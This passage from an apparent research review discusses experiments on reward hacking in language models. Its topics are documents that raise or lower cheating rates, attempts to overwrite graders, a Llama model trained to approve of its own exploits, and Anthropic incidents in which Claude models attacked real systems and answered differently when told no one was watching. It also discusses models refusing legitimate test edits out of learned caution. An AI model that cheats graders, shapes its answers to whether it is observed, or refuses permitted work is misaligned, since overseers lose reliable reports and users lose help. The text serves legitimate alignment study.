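| Claude Haiku, cheating | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The documents that described Claude as honest reduced cheating by more than a quarter in both models, and the other set nearly doubled it. These results support part of the case for a general disposition. But in the largest model, reasoning about reward became more common even as cheating fell. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some documents claimed that following the user's intent was the best way to maximize reward. The model may have cheated less partly because it expected honesty to bring more reward, which could not be inferred from the hack rate alone.

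Serious coding exploits were rare in all three conditions. When Haiku could overwrite the function that graded its Python code, it tried to in 0.02% of cases without the documents, 0.01% after the honest set and 0.09% after the other set. The difference between the first two rates is too small to show that the honest documents helped.

The effects only partly survived further training. On the file-handling tasks, Haiku trained on the honest documents still cheated less after reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, but supervised training on example conversations removed the difference. Either kind of training reduced attempts to overwrite the grader to about zero, whichever documents the model had seen. Hu and colleagues expect that using both in sequence, as is usual in production, would weaken the effects further.

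The documents can also change what a model says about cheating without having the expected effect on later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favorably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own exploits. Jose and Stastny then rewarded it for cheating on impossible coding problems, expecting that its acceptance of cheating would keep it from becoming misaligned in other ways.

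The model that had seen the documents became more misaligned than one that had not. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them between 0.25 and 0.36. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable did prevent wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a new association but do not easily override one the model already has, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

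This result also complicates the method of Højmark and colleagues, which uses similar documents to change a model's beliefs. A penalized model might show no grader gap because the documents failed to change the belief that guides its behavior. A large gap is more informative, because it requires the documents to have affected the model's actions.

### Reasons that a model gives

If a penalized model leaves a leaked fix alone and explains that copying it would be cheating, the explanation is only weak evidence that the model values not cheating. It could have learned to give this explanation when it learned to avoid leaked fixes, or learned that graders reward such explanations. Jose and Stastny's model gave consistent answers about its beliefs under many kinds of questioning, but those answers did not predict how training would change it.

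In its first report on the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems, Anthropic accepted that the models had believed they were in a simulation, because they repeatedly said so in their reasoning. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Claude Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions inconsistently, and it admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

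Changing the evidence the model saw was more informative. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, with clearer evidence that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers could similarly restart a penalized model just before it decides whether to read the git history, and add or remove signs of monitoring. If its choice changes while its explanation stays the same, the explanation is probably not the real reason.

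A missing explanation is also weak evidence because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them. They cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Such monitors can reveal beliefs that the model leaves out of its reasoning, but being aware of a grader does not show that the model is acting to please it.

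### Excess caution

A model that has learned only surface cues is likely to avoid some legitimate actions. If it avoids every change to `test.py`, it will also refuse to correct a faulty test when the user asks it to. If it has learned to stop whenever a task seems suspicious, it will give up on some tasks it could have solved honestly. A model that has learned why tampering is wrong should make fewer of these mistakes.

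The available measurements cover only part of this. In *Steering RL Training*, models penalized with exact labels solved at least as many problems as a model trained without the loophole, so the penalty did not make them overcautious in general. But the LeetCode problems never required a legitimate change to the tests, so the experiment could not show whether the penalty made models avoid such changes. Neither Anthropic's early worry about laziness nor Goodhart Labs' calculator experiment concerned the effect of such a penalty.

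Some methods that reduce cheating also interfere with honest work, which the hack rate alone does not show. When the researchers strongly steered Qwen3.6-27B toward a human evaluator, it more often wrote friendly remarks about competition math problems instead of committing to an answer. Hu and colleagues found that models trained on either set of documents wrote correct Python functions less often.

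No published experiment appears to have measured whether a model penalized for planted exploits also avoids legitimate edits to tests. Researchers could adapt ImpossibleBench to measure this by telling the model that a test contains an error and asking it to correct the test. If an unpenalized copy of the model made the correction in 95% of attempts and the penalized model in only 60%, the penalty would have taught the model to avoid editing tests in general, including edits that the user wanted.

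Refusing legitimate edits to test files would be evidence against a well-understood value, but it would not establish pattern avoidance. A model that expects punishment might also avoid such edits in case a detector flags them as tampering, especially if false alarms reduced its reward during training. Researchers could repeat the request with convincing evidence that no automated monitor is checking the files. If the model then makes the edit, fear of detection is the more likely explanation, because a habit of avoiding test files should persist.

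A model that edits tests whenever the user asks, and never otherwise, could still be following a learned pattern. A large model could easily learn the simple rule "Do not edit tests without permission" from the penalty, and that rule would not stop it from copying a fix from the git history. Normal behavior on legitimate edits would therefore rule out only the crudest kind of pattern avoidance, in which the model avoids all test edits.
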